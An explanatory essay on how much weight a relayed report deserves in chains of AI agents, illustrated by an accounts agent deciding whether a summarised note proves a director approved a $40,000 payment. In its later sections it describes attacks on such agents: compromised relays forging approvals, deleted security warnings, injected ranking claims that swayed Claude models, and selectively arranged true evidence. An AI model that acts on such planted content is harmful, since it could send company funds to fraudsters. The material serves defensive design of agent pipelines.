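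No log entry can prove an opinion about a supplier. Defenders can reply that an opinion does damage only when an agent acts on it, and that the external check will apply then. This works for actions that go through a tool, but people act on summaries too. If the summarising agent wrongly tells the director that the supplier has confirmed its new account, the director may sign the approval, and the payment tool will accept it as valid.

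## How much a report is worth after several links

The accounts agent and a director who signs an approval because of a mistaken summary both have to judge how much a report is worth after other people or programs have passed it on. Philosophers, clergymen and mathematicians debated this problem for more than a century, mostly in connection with ancient history and the Gospels. Much of their arithmetic also applies to the payment note.

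### An old dispute about copies

English courts in John Locke's day accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses who vouched for it. Locke thought this sensible and generalised it in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), arguing that testimony loses force with each step away from the event. He complained that some people did the opposite, treating an old opinion as certain because so many writers had repeated it.

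In *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*, a French translation of his 1699 Latin treatise, John Craig tried to calculate how fast testimony loses force as it passes from one witness to the next. In his model, each additional witness adds the same amount of suspicion, and time adds suspicion in proportion to its square. He assumed that each witness removes a tenth of the probability that one historian passes on, and that the first fifty years remove another hundredth. Starting from four historians, he found that a purely oral history of Christ would have lost its force by about 800. He gave written history ten times the starting strength, which made it last until about 3150, and concluded that Christ must return before then.

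Craig chose these rates without any data. He also added probabilities freely, and calculated that in 1696 the written history of Christ was worth the spoken word of 28 disciples. Because his quantity can reach 28, it is not a probability in the modern sense. Dale's *Craig, John* explains it by comparing how probable the testimony is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

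The ratio of those two numbers, which statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*, is a convenient measure of what a report is worth. If the payment note is 19 times as likely to appear when the director has approved the payment as when the director has not, its likelihood ratio is 19. The odds of approval after reading the note are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so even odds become 19 to 1. A ratio of 1 means the note carries no information.

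In an anonymous essay of the same year, *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, George Hooper, Bishop of Bath and Wells, multiplied credibilities, whereas Craig had used subtraction. If each reporter gives five sixths of full certainty, a second-hand report gives five sixths of five sixths. Hooper compared this with money due in the future. At 6 per cent interest, a sum payable in twelve years is worth about half as much today, and a report that keeps 100/106 of its credibility at each step has about half left after twelve steps. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a similar example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If twenty witnesses pass on a story one after another and each is right nine times in ten, its probability falls below one eighth. Laplace compared the effect to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass.

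If every link weakens a report, people should by now doubt that Julius Caesar existed, because so many copyists stand between the eyewitnesses and a modern history book. David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He accepted that probabilities generally diminish with each link, but made an exception for printed history because its links are all of the same kind. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, and someone who knows one link knows them all. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* connect his discussion with the argument that merely probable evidence for Christianity must eventually dwindle to nothing.

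Hume's argument isn't enough as arithmetic, because a chain of five identical links that each fail independently 5 per cent of the time will fail more often than a single link. He was mainly explaining why a long chain of copies doesn't tire the imagination, but two similar arguments are better.

Copying can be so accurate that the loss of credibility hardly matters. Hooper calculated that if each copy keeps 100/101 of the credibility of the one before, a report's credibility doesn't fall to half until the seventieth copy. If each copy lasted a century, that would take 7,000 years.

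Links may also fail together, and losses multiply only to the extent that links fail independently. Suppose printers of a certain kind either all copy faithfully or all fail to, and a reader is 95 per cent sure that they copy faithfully. The text is then as likely to be intact after a thousand copies as after one, at 95 per cent.

Hume's exception applies to a database that stores the payment note unchanged, but not to an agent that summarises the note. Somebody has to measure that agent's error rate.

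### Relays that make mistakes

In the simplest model, the message is a yes or no answer, such as whether the director approved the payment. The first relay receives the true answer, and no relay checks what it receives. Each relay accidentally flips the answer with probability *e*, whether it is yes or no, and independently of the other relays.

Let r(n) be the probability that the message is right after n links. It is right after one more link if it was right and the relay left it alone, or if it was wrong and the relay flipped it back:

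r(n+1) = (1 − e) r(n) + e (1 − r(n))

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

r(n+1) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(r(n) − ½)

Each link therefore shrinks the distance from one half by the same factor. Since r(0) = 1, the result is

r(n) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the message is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, or (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ). If e is 5 per cent, the ratio is 19 after one link, about 3.9 after five and 2.1 after ten. Most of the loss comes early, with the second link alone halving the ratio. The ratio never falls below 1, so a long chain of honest but careless relays makes a report worthless without turning it into evidence for the opposite.

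Laplace, in *De la Probabilité des Témoignages*, had a more general version, in which witnesses report which of several numbered tickets someone drew from an urn. With k tickets and the same error rate at every link, his formula becomes

r(n) = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)(1 − ke/(k − 1))ⁿ

With two tickets, this is the yes-or-no formula again. With very many tickets, it comes close to (1 − e)ⁿ, the plain product that Hooper used. In every case, as links are added, the probability falls towards 1/k, its value before any report.

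In Laplace's example of twenty witnesses, the value of the final report depends heavily on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the report raises the probability from 50 per cent to only 50.6 per cent, which makes it practically useless. When the report names one ticket drawn from a thousand, it raises that ticket's probability from 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent, more than a hundred times what it was. A chance error seldom produces the true number, so a specific report keeps more of its value than a simple yes.

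The payment note contains both kinds of claim. After five links with a 5 per cent error rate, its statement that the director approved the payment has a likelihood ratio of only 3.9. An account number that passed through the same links is about 77 per cent likely to be the one the director sent, even though nobody could have guessed it beforehand. But this assumes wrong numbers are random. Laplace warned that a witness who lies may have a motive for naming a particular ticket, and a fraudster likewise wants a particular account number in the note.

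### Relays that somebody controls

Suppose that five relays stand between the director and the accounts agent, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being under a fraudster's control. The calculation also assumes the following:

- A controlled relay always writes that the director approved the payment, whatever it received.
- The other relays pass on exactly what they receive.
- The first relay has access to the director's real decision, so nobody has forged the email it reads.
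- Relays fall under control independently of each other, and no more often when the director has not approved the payment.

If the director approved, the note is certain to report it. If not, the note reports an approval only when the fraudster controls at least one relay, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.049, or about 20. Better summarising could not raise this ratio, because the calculation already assumes the honest relays make no mistakes.

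How far the accounts agent should believe the note depends on how likely an approval already seemed. If an invoice was due and an approval was as likely as not, the note raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 95. If nobody had ordered anything from this supplier and the agent put the chance of an approval at 1 per cent, the note raises it only to about 17. Laplace made the same point with an urn that holds one white ball and many black ones. A witness who is right 95 times in 100 reports that someone drew the white ball. If there are 99 black balls, the report is probably false, because the witness makes mistakes more often than people draw the white ball.

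If a note passes through n links, each with a chance q of being controlled, its likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). When nq is small, this is close to 1/(nq), so doubling the number of links roughly halves the ratio.

| Links | Likelihood ratio, 5% accidental flips | Likelihood ratio, 1% chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 100 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

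The levels differ so much because the columns use different rates. With a 1 per cent rate of accidental flips, five links would give a ratio of 19.8, almost the same as for control. Running the same email through the chain again helps with accidental flips, which vary between attempts, but not with a controlled relay, which gives the same false answer every time. In the control model, a note saying that the director *refused* would be conclusive, because this fraudster never writes one. A competitor trying to starve the supplier of cash would instead falsely report refusals.

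Assuming that the relays are compromised independently is close to the worst case. Without that assumption, the chance that at least one is compromised can be anywhere from 1 per cent, if a single break-in always compromises all five, to 5 per cent, if no two are ever compromised at the same time. The likelihood ratio correspondingly ranges from 100 down to 20. Allowing a 1 per cent chance that the email is forged has the same effect as adding a sixth relay and lowers the ratio to 17.

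The assumption about timing causes a larger error. Fraudsters break in to get a payment that nobody approved. If each relay has a 5 per cent chance of being under a fraudster's control whenever the director has not approved the payment, the ratio drops to 4.4, and a starting probability of 50 per cent rises to only 82 per cent.

### What a check is worth

Hooper measured a report's credibility by what a person would pay to insure against its being false. Someone who hears of a £1,200 gift and would give up to a sixth of it for that insurance has, in his terms, five sixths of certainty. The same method applies to the payment. At 95 per cent, there is a 4.7 per cent chance that the director approved nothing. If the company would lose the whole $40,000 in that case, the expected loss is about $1,870. An accounts agent that would otherwise pay should therefore be willing to spend up to that amount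 on a check that is always right, and a phone call costs only $5.

The agent can also hold the payment, and this changes the sum. Let P be the probability that the approval is genuine, L the loss from paying without one, and D the cost of holding back a payment that the director did approve. Without a check, the agent should choose whichever has the smaller expected cost: (1 − P)L for paying or P × D for holding. A perfect check removes that cost, so it is worth

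min[(1 − P)L, P × D]

Suppose that holding back a genuine payment would cost the company $5,000 because it would lose a shipment. If the payment is 95 per cent likely to be genuine, an agent that can't check should pay, and a phone call to check is worth the full $1,870. If a delay would cost only $500, an agent that can't check should hold the payment, and the call is worth about $477 because it lets a genuine payment go out. If the payment is 17 per cent likely to be genuine and the $5,000 shipment is at stake, the agent should also hold, and the call is worth about $850. The call is worth more than it costs in all these cases.

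Few checks are perfect, but if the phone call exposes nine in ten false approvals and never casts doubt on a genuine one, it still saves nine tenths of the $1,870, or about $1,680. Asking the summarising agent whether it is sure would save nothing if the fraudster controls that agent. A call to the director on a known number bypasses all five relays. Verifying only the text that left the third relay would remove the last two relays from the calculation and raise the likelihood ratio from 20 to 34, a much smaller improvement than going to the source.

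### Whether trust passes along the chain

The accounts agent may know something about the summarising agent but nothing about the mail filter that the summarising agent relies on. If it trusts the summarising agent, does it thereby trust the filter? Columbia University's *Transitive Trust* answers yes and adds that the party at the end often doesn't know it. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, deny that people have to accept this. They object to any account of trust that lets B add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

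Separating reliance from trust resolves much of the disagreement. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, agrees that if Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a philosopher's blog post, likewise treats reliance as transitive. In this sense the accounts agent is exposed to every fault in the mail filter, but that exposure doesn't give it a reason to accept the filter's claims.

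Christianson illustrates the gap with the example of a garage. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol, who has always done excellent work for him. But Carol is attracted to Bob and gives him special treatment, so Alice gets worse service than he does. Bob's trust is justified and he tells the truth, yet his experience is poor evidence of how Carol will treat anyone else.

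Alice trusted Bob's judgement of garages, which is different from trusting his word about, say, what he paid. Likewise, if the summarising agent vouches for a new invoice-reading agent, the accounts agent needs grounds for trusting the summarising agent's referrals, and a thousand accurate summaries do not provide them.

Christianson also constructs an argument that trust is transitive and shows where it fails. He treats trust as a rule of inference. If Alice trusts Bob about some matter and believes that he has asserted something about it, she believes what he asserted. Suppose Carol tells Alice something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe it if he heard it, because he trusts Carol, and that she should believe it too, because she considers Bob competent. But the argument never relies on Bob being honest, which suggests that it is flawed.

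In his counterexample, Carol keeps the backup key to Bob's online data, and someone threatens to cut her power while Bob is offline. She gives Alice a string of characters and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Bob and Carol have agreed that this message means she has destroyed the key. Alice believes that the string is Bob's key, but Bob would not, even though he trusts Carol completely. He and Carol have deceived Alice, but Bob has not betrayed her trust in him, because he has said nothing to her or to anyone else. Alice was wrong to assume that Bob would understand the message as she did.

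Software can produce the same confusion without any secret code. A mail filter might stamp messages "approved" when they pass a virus scan. The summarising agent can safely rely on the stamp because its instructions explain it. But if the stamp appears in the note, the accounts agent may read it as the director's approval, even though every relay has worked correctly.

A long chain of referrals also adds to the parties that a receiver has to trust. In *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, Herald, Clarke and Christianson observe that the common systems for distributing public keys implicitly assume transitive trust. Christianson describes a tree of certification authorities in which someone on one branch wants the key of someone on another. The request has to go up to a shared authority and down again, so every user must trust the entire tree. A payment tool that checks signed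 approvals needs the director's public key, and if that key arrives through a chain of referrals, the tool can trust the signature only as much as it trusts the chain.

### Jøsang's discount

The calculations so far use a single probability for each link, which doesn't show how much evidence an agent has about the relay. A relay that was right in 500 of 1,000 tests and a relay that nobody has tested might both get a probability of one half. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed *subjective logic* to represent this difference. An opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. The well-tested relay might get (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the untested one (0, 0, 1). In *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, Jøsang also separates trust in a key from trust in a party's recommendations.

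The discount operator combines an opinion about a relay with the opinion that the relay passes on. Write (b₁, d₁, u₁) for what the receiver thinks of the relay as a source of recommendations, and (b₂, d₂, u₂) for the relay's opinion that the director approved the payment. The receiver's resulting opinion is

b = b₁b₂
d = b₁d₂
u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

The receiver adopts the relay's belief and disbelief in a claim in proportion to its own belief in the relay. The rest becomes uncertainty, including the receiver's disbelief in the relay, because a source being unreliable is no reason to believe the opposite of what it reports.

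Suppose the agent that first reads the email holds the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and each receiver in the chain rates the relay before it at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). After one discount the opinion is (0.72, 0.09, 0.19). After five it is about (0.47, 0.06, 0.47), and after ten it is about (0.28, 0.03, 0.69). Belief and disbelief shrink in the same proportion, and uncertainty takes up the rest. The accounts agent at the end of a long chain has therefore learned little, and would be wrong to conclude that the director probably refused.

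To act on such an opinion, the agent can turn it into a probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate, which is how common approvals are in general, and adding the result to the belief. With a base rate of one half, the opinion after five discounts gives 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.47, or about 71 per cent. With a base rate of 1 per cent, it gives about 48 per cent, far above the 17 per cent in the control example. The inputs differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap arises because the base rate affects only the uncertain part. The operator does not account for how often a false report would have produced the belief of 0.47. If the first agent ignored the rarity of such approvals when it formed its opinion, the discount will not correct the mistake.

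Jøsang's discount operator also discards information about a predictable liar. In Laplace's yes-or-no formula, a witness who always lies is as useful as one who always tells the truth, and two consistent liars in a row restore the original message. Jøsang's operator turns their reports into complete uncertainty. That is sensible for most distrusted software, which fails irregularly. It is also safer against an attacker, who can stop lying as soon as the receiver starts inverting the messages. But no physical process determines the correct discount, so a company has to choose an operator by whether its results make sense for the company's relays.

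### Weakest-link rules

The Columbia notes state that a network of trust is as secure as its weakest link. Similarly, *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), which draws on the work of evidence scholar David Schum, explains that reasonable doubt about any one of a single witness's truthfulness, objectivity or powers of observation is enough to discredit a report, however good the witness is in the other respects.

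Expressed numerically, the rule scores a chain by the reliability of its least reliable relay. If relays fail independently, this score is close to the chance that they all work when one is much worse than the others. With four relays at 99 per cent and one at 60 per cent, the score is 60 per cent and the chance that all five work is 58 per cent. The score is too high when the relays are equally reliable. Five relays at 95 per cent score 95 per cent, but the chance that all five work is 77 per cent. Fifty such relays would get the same score, though the chance that all fifty work is below 8 per cent.

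Without the assumption of independence, the chance that all five work can be anything from 75 to 95 per cent. The top of that range is the weakest-link score, which applies when all the relays fail on the same occasions. That score is therefore the best case for a chain, though people often call it conservative.

Compared with an average, it *is* conservative. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, combine several scores for one AI agent, covering matters such as its factual reliability and its behaviour, with a formula that can be tuned between the two:

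Φ = (Σ αᵢTᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p < 0

Here the Tᵢ are the scores and the αᵢ are weights that add up to 1. As p becomes more negative, Φ approaches the lowest score. With equal weights, the four good relays and one bad one have an ordinary average of 91 per cent, a score of 88 at p = −1, and a limit of 60. A good average can hide a relay that is wrong two times in five. But the formula gives five relays at 95 per cent a score of 95 for every p, so a company that used it for chains would have to account for their length separately.

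### When two chains agree

Hooper thought parallel chains could make up for the losses along each one. Two independent reporters who each give five sixths of certainty leave only a sixth of a sixth in doubt, and ten who each give one half leave less than a thousandth. The accounts agent might therefore ask for a second note from another agent. If two independent chains of five relays agreed, each with a likelihood ratio of 20.4, their combined ratio would be about 416. An approval that started with a 1 per cent chance would then be about 81 per cent likely, compared with 17 per cent after one note.

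Now suppose that both chains start with the same mail filter, and that 1 per cent of the time a fraudster controls the filter and therefore both notes. The combined ratio falls to about 87 and the probability to 47 per cent. Adding more chains behind the same filter can't raise the ratio above 100. If the fraudster forged the email that both agents read, their agreement shows only that the email exists. Locke warned that a claim resting on a single witness is only as credible as that witness, even if hundreds of later writers cite it.

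Agents in different chains may also run on the same model. Suppose that two summarising agents each misreport approvals 5 per cent of the time, equally often in both directions. If their errors were independent, two matching notes would have a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. But if the agents share a model and read the same email, a sentence that misleads one will often mislead the other. Suppose that both make the same mistake on 4 per cent of emails, and that the rest of their errors are independent. Two matching notes then have a ratio of about 23, compared with 19 for a note from one agent. These rates are illustrative, but a second agent adds little evidence when most errors are common to both.

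Shared failures have the opposite effect within a single chain. If five relays run on one server, and breaking into it gives a fraudster all five, the chance that he controls the chain is 1 per cent and the likelihood ratio is 100 instead of 20. Using relays from five different vendors would make the chain easier to attack, because breaking into any one of them would be enough. The company should look for variety between chains that are meant to confirm each other.

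Laplace saw that collusion does most harm where agreement seems most impressive. Two liars are unlikely to name the same ticket out of a thousand by chance, so if two witnesses agree on a number, it is almost certainly right. That confidence drops sharply if the witnesses could have coordinated. Similarly, two notes with the same new account number are strong evidence against a typing error, but a fraudster who can write to both agents will give them the same number.

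Agents can also come to agree by reading each other's messages. Ólafsson describes groups that check outside claims strictly but accept what fellow members tell them more readily. This saves effort, but if one member accepts a false claim, the others may all come to believe it. Stricter checks inside the group reduce that risk but save less effort, and checking members as strictly as outsiders would save none. In a company whose agents share a memory store, the summarising agent's false approval might appear an hour later in a cash-flow forecast and a supplier report. The accounts agent would then find three documents that agree, all copied from one note.

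## Whether an uninspectable chain is itself a reason for doubt

To calculate how much weight to give a relayed report, the accounts agent needs an estimate of how often relays fail or fall under an attacker's control, and it usually has none. It knows only that attackers sometimes compromise relays, and that the payment note could look the same if they had compromised the relays behind it. Does that knowledge alone count against believing the note? The answer matters most on the default trust view, which lets an agent believe what it is told unless it has a defeater. If opacity is always a defeater, an agent at the end of an opaque chain can never rely on the default. The answer matters less on the earned trust view, because an agent without positive grounds for trusting the relays has no justification to lose.

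### Pollock's and Lackey's defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist called Herbert then provides a rebutting defeater by saying that some swans are not white. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a reliable friend called Simon says that Herbert is incompetent, the listener loses the reason for believing Herbert but gains no reason to think he is wrong, since he may be right by luck. The listener can then go back to believing that all swans are white.

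The accounts agent would have a rebutting defeater if the director's assistant wrote that the director had turned the payment down. It would have an undercutting defeater if the IT department said that the summarising agent had been marking every invoice as approved since last night's update. In that case, the director might still have approved the payment.

Jennifer Lackey sorts defeaters by whether the hearer has the doubt. Graham and Lyons explain in *The Structure of Defeat* that her *doxastic defeaters* are doubts or beliefs the hearer has which indicate that another of the hearer's beliefs is false or unreliably formed. They need not be true or even justified. Suppose the accounts agent misreads an error log from a different program and concludes that the summarising agent is broken. On Lackey's account, the accounts agent is no longer justified in believing the note, even though its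 suspicion is baseless.

Lackey's *normative defeaters* are doubts that the hearer ought to have, given the evidence she already has. In her example, a normally reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice dismisses the diagnosis for no good reason, then sees a car accident on her way out. She has a normative defeater for her belief that the accident happened, even though the diagnosis is false. The accounts agent would be in Alice's position if it had received the IT department's announcement and still treated the note as settled.

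Graham and Lyons reject both of Lackey's categories. They hold that an unjustified belief can't defeat a justified one, so an agent with a baseless suspicion should drop it and keep believing the note. They agree that Alice's belief is defeated, but think the optometrist's report defeats it directly, without Alice having any duty to believe the report. In their example, Edwina phones David to say that it is raining, and then Fiona phones to say that it isn't. If David has no reason to trust one over the other, he should stop believing that it is raining, but he has no duty to believe Fiona.

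Tiozzo (2025), in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, replies that rationality requires coherence as well as responding to evidence. Someone who relies on an informant while believing, on a gut feeling, that the informant is untrustworthy has incoherent beliefs. Dropping the suspicion would restore coherence, but until then it is a real, if temporary, defeater. If Tiozzo is right, an attacker can undermine an agent's justified beliefs by making it suspicious, without giving it any evidence.

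Some philosophers use the term "normative defeater" for evidence that a person lacks but should have obtained, such as a letter under the doormat that she had reason to look for. In the payment case, the defeater could be what the supplier would have said if the accounts agent had phoned.

### The argument for a standing doubt

On Pollock's definition, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that one would have this evidence only if the conclusion were true. Opacity seems to provide such a reason:

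1. Attackers sometimes compromise relays, and relays sometimes fail by themselves.
2. If either had happened here, the accounts agent could have received the same note and would have been unable to tell the difference.
3. So the agent has a reason to doubt that it would have received the note only if the director had approved the payment.
4. The agent therefore has an undercutting defeater for this note, and for every other note that reaches it through an opaque chain.

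The usual objection is that this argument proves too much, because most human testimony is equally opaque. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a minister has resigned can't examine the reporter's notes or question the sources, and knows that newspapers sometimes print falsehoods. If the argument worked, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the news. It would also undermine beliefs based on sight. Learning that a red lamp is shining on an object defeats the belief that the object is red, but merely knowing that red lamps exist does not.

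If being unable to inspect a source were itself a reason for doubt, a model would also have reason to doubt what it learned in training, since it can't inspect its training data. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) uses a similar argument in one of its adversarial prompts, which tells the model that it learned everything from data, has "no principled way to check any of that", and must treat all claims with equal uncertainty. If an agent accepted that it shouldn't trust anything whose source it can't inspect, a fraudster could use the same reasoning to make it doubt the company's payment rules.

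Defenders of the standing doubt can reply that human testimony is less opaque than it looks. A listener can question a speaker, and rival newspapers have reason to expose each other's mistakes. An attacker who broke into the vendor of a popular summarising agent could also falsify notes at a thousand companies at once. These are good reasons to be more careful with software, but they mostly concern how easily people can expose errors and how far attacks spread. A relay with open code and a poor security record deserves less trust than a sealed one that has withstood years of attacks.

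The argument does show that the agent should be less than certain. Graham and Lyons criticise Pollock's original definition for leaving out partial defeat, in which a consideration weakens a justification without destroying it. Knowing that attackers control one relay in a hundred is a partial defeater, and its weight depends on that rate. Opacity makes it harder for the agent to find more specific defeaters or answer those it already has. Suppose the IT department warns that an attacker has compromised one of five mail filters. An agent that could read the routing log might find that its note had passed through a different filter, and could then believe the note again. Without the log, the agent has to apply the warning to every note.

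General suspicion also seems to help little in practice. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) describes tests in which models reasoned from databases that the researchers had corrupted. Most models caught the corruption when a second prompt described the specific attack, but a prompt that asked them to challenge their conclusions without naming the attack was practically useless. Telling the accounts agent that its relays might be compromised similarly gives it little to look for.

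### Likely attacks, motives and skipped checks

A middle position is that a chain the agent cannot inspect is a reason for doubt only when an attack is likely, when someone would gain by deceiving the agent, or when the agent skipped a check it could have made. The agent could then believe a note about a supplier's opening hours but would have to doubt one about the supplier's new bank details.

The likelihood of attack is the simplest of these conditions. If fraudsters have targeted three similar companies this month, the agent has ordinary evidence of danger, and it can't inspect the chain to rule out an attack on itself. But it may depend on the same chain for news of those attacks.

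Motive is harder to judge because a harmless-looking note may be preparation for a later fraud. Suppose a note on Monday gives a new phone number for the supplier. No money moves, so nobody seems to gain. On Thursday, the note about the new bank account arrives, and the accounts agent sensibly phones the supplier to confirm it, but it uses Monday's number and reaches the fraudster. The agent should therefore consider what later decisions will depend on a note, and be as careful about a supplier's contact details as about a payment.

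The skipped-check condition treats evidence that the agent should have gathered as a defeater. Suppose two accounts agents receive the same note. One could phone the supplier but doesn't, and the other has no phone. They have the same evidence, and the first agent's failure to call doesn't make the note less likely to be true. If the skipped call defeats only the first agent's belief, the second agent is, oddly, better justified because it has no phone. It makes more sense to say that the first agent was wrong to pay without calling. The second agent shouldn't send $40,000 either, but should hold the payment and ask someone who can call.

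An agent also has to notice that it needs a check. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) distinguishes this ability from choosing a suitable check and from using the result. It proposes comparing how agents perform when told which check to make with how they perform when the same check is merely available. Results in *The Synthetic Web* (2026) suggest that recognising the need is a weak point. When the researchers placed one false item at the top of the search results, models with unrestricted access to truthful sources used their tools about as much as before and remained confident in their wrong answers. But some failed after many searches because they didn't use the evidence they had found, so telling agents to check more often won't always help.

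### When silence is evidence

An agent that can't inspect a chain might still reason that someone would have warned it if anything were wrong. People often reason this way. Someone who follows the news can dismiss a claim that the prime minister resigned yesterday, because such news would have reached them. Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), and Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions for relying on it. Suppose the accounts agent infers from the lack of a warning that nobody has hacked the supplier's email. In this case, the conditions are roughly as follows:

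- Someone, such as the company's security team, looks out for such problems.
- The team would reliably discover and report a problem of this kind.
- The team has had enough time to do so.
- No warning has arrived.
- The agent would have noticed a warning if one had arrived.

An opaque chain can undermine this inference from silence without the agent knowing. If the security team's warnings reach the accounts agent only through the summarising agent, a fraudster who controls the summarising agent can delete them. The accounts agent would then hear nothing whether or not there was a problem, so it could learn nothing from the silence. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that, for the inference to work, evidence must spread beyond the source that first finds it. For example, national news agencies often depend on global ones, which depend on reporters in the field.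 Someone at the end of such a chain can infer something from silence only if every link would have passed on the news.

Timing is also a problem in the payment case, because a forged change of bank details may come to light only when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. Hearing nothing in the first hour is therefore little evidence that the change was genuine.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, adds that the reasoning doesn't work for minor or obscure matters. Experts date the eruption of the Santorini volcano to between 1627 and 1600 BCE. If a video puts it around 2500 BCE, a layperson can't dismiss the claim on the grounds that they would have heard if experts had changed their minds, because the media might not report it. A small supplier's bank details are similarly obscure, and even a competent security team may not be monitoring them. Levy also points out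 that people can wrongly believe they would have heard, with nothing in their own experience to show them the mistake. An agent can't tell from a lack of warnings whether the company has no problems or an attacker is blocking its alerts.

The company can make the absence of a warning informative again by sending warnings through a separate route, such as a list of suspended suppliers that the payment tool reads directly. Or the security team could send a signed, dated message every hour confirming that it has no open warnings. An attacker who controlled a relay could still block a warning but couldn't forge the hourly message, so the accounts agent would have a reason to stop paying if that message didn't arrive.

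### Warning signs in the message

The agent can also look for warning signs in the message itself. The usual candidates are urgency, a claim of special authority, a widening of permissions, and content that doesn't fit the channel it came through. Each of these counts against a message only if it is more common in false messages than in genuine ones.

Urgency is weak evidence against a payment request in a finance department, because many genuine payments are urgent at the end of a quarter. But urgency also leaves less time for a warning to arrive, so an agent that has to pay within ten minutes can't infer much from the absence of objections.

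A claim of special authority is more suspicious when the company keeps a record of who may approve what. If a note says the summarising agent now has full payment powers, the record should list them, and if it doesn't, the agent reading the note has good reason to doubt it. Without such a record, the claim may be little reason for suspicion, since honest summaries often mention people's titles.

Models don't necessarily become suspicious when they see such features. Paeng (*The Injection Paradox*, 2026) asked models to recommend wireless earbuds based on 40 documents, then added an emotional story, signs of being up to date, and a false claim that the product was ranked first to one of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the product in its top two in 70 per cent of trials, up from 26 per cent before the edit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 14 to 37 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate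 the effects of the three additions, and people choosing earbuds may reasonably care about rankings, but the false claim didn't stop these models from recommending the product more often.

Wider permissions are the hardest sign for a fraudster to remove. A forger can easily write in a calm tone, but can't leave out the new bank account without giving up the money. Genuine permissions also widen, so the sign doesn't show that a note is false, but it does show where a mistake would be expensive. A fraudster can make the sign less obvious by getting the account added to the supplier database and requesting the payment a week later, so the company needs to check changes to the database as carefully as payments.

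A mismatch between a channel and its content is a more useful warning sign when the channel has a narrow job. If a mail filter that should return only "safe" or "unsafe" returns an instruction to pay someone, it is almost certainly faulty or compromised. A summarising agent may write about anything in the mailbox. A bare command to pay would still be odd coming from it, but a report that the director approved the payment would look normal, so an attacker can avoid the mismatch by having the agent report an approval.

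### Removing and planting warning signs

*Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) considers settings in which public statements depend on chains of testimony, inference and institutional certification. People and AI systems in these settings may have reasons to distort, omit or fabricate information, or to be deliberately vague. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that familiar accounts of echo chambers and misinformation overlook how deceivers exploit the commitments that normally make statements trustworthy. Deceivers can also make a chain of inferences harder to audit, so an attacker may have caused the opacity. If the company has always kept the summarising agent's logs and they disappear on the day of a $40,000 payment, that is evidence of an attack in a way that never having had logs would not be.

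An attacker can also exploit the way an agent scores what it reads. *Win by Silence* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) studies a system for evaluating business plans that can give a plan a higher score when it becomes less explicit. Suppose a scorer multiplies the chances of success at each stage. A plan with three stages at 80 per cent each scores 51 per cent, but leaving one stage out of the description raises the score to 64 per cent without making the plan any safer. Similarly, if the accounts agent only counts warning signs, the note with the least detail will look safest. The company could require every approval to state the sender's address, the time and the result of the sender check, and treat a missing field as a reason to hold the payment. A fraudster who controls the summarising agent could still fill in the fields falsely, so at least one of them should come from a system the fraudster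 can't write to.

A deceiver may not need to say anything false. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a feed of true posts, built from selected evidence to make a model accept a claim that the evidence does not establish. The producers deceive by choosing which facts to include, how to break them up and what order to put them in. A fraudster could do the same with three true notes to the accounts agent: the supplier has opened a new account, the director discussed the supplier's invoices on Monday, and $40,000 falls due today. The agent might conclude that the director approved payment to the new account, though none of the notes reports an approval. Checking each note separately would find no error, so the agent also has to check whether the notes together support the conclusion.

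Attackers can also plant false warning signs to discredit honest sources. *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2021) divides trust into trust in a party's integrity and in its competence. An attacker can target the first by accusing the summarising agent of taking orders from a fraudster, or the second by accusing it of misreading invoices. Alice's case shows why these accusations work even if only evidence can defeat a belief. The optometrist was wrong, but his report still gave her a good reason to doubt her eyes.

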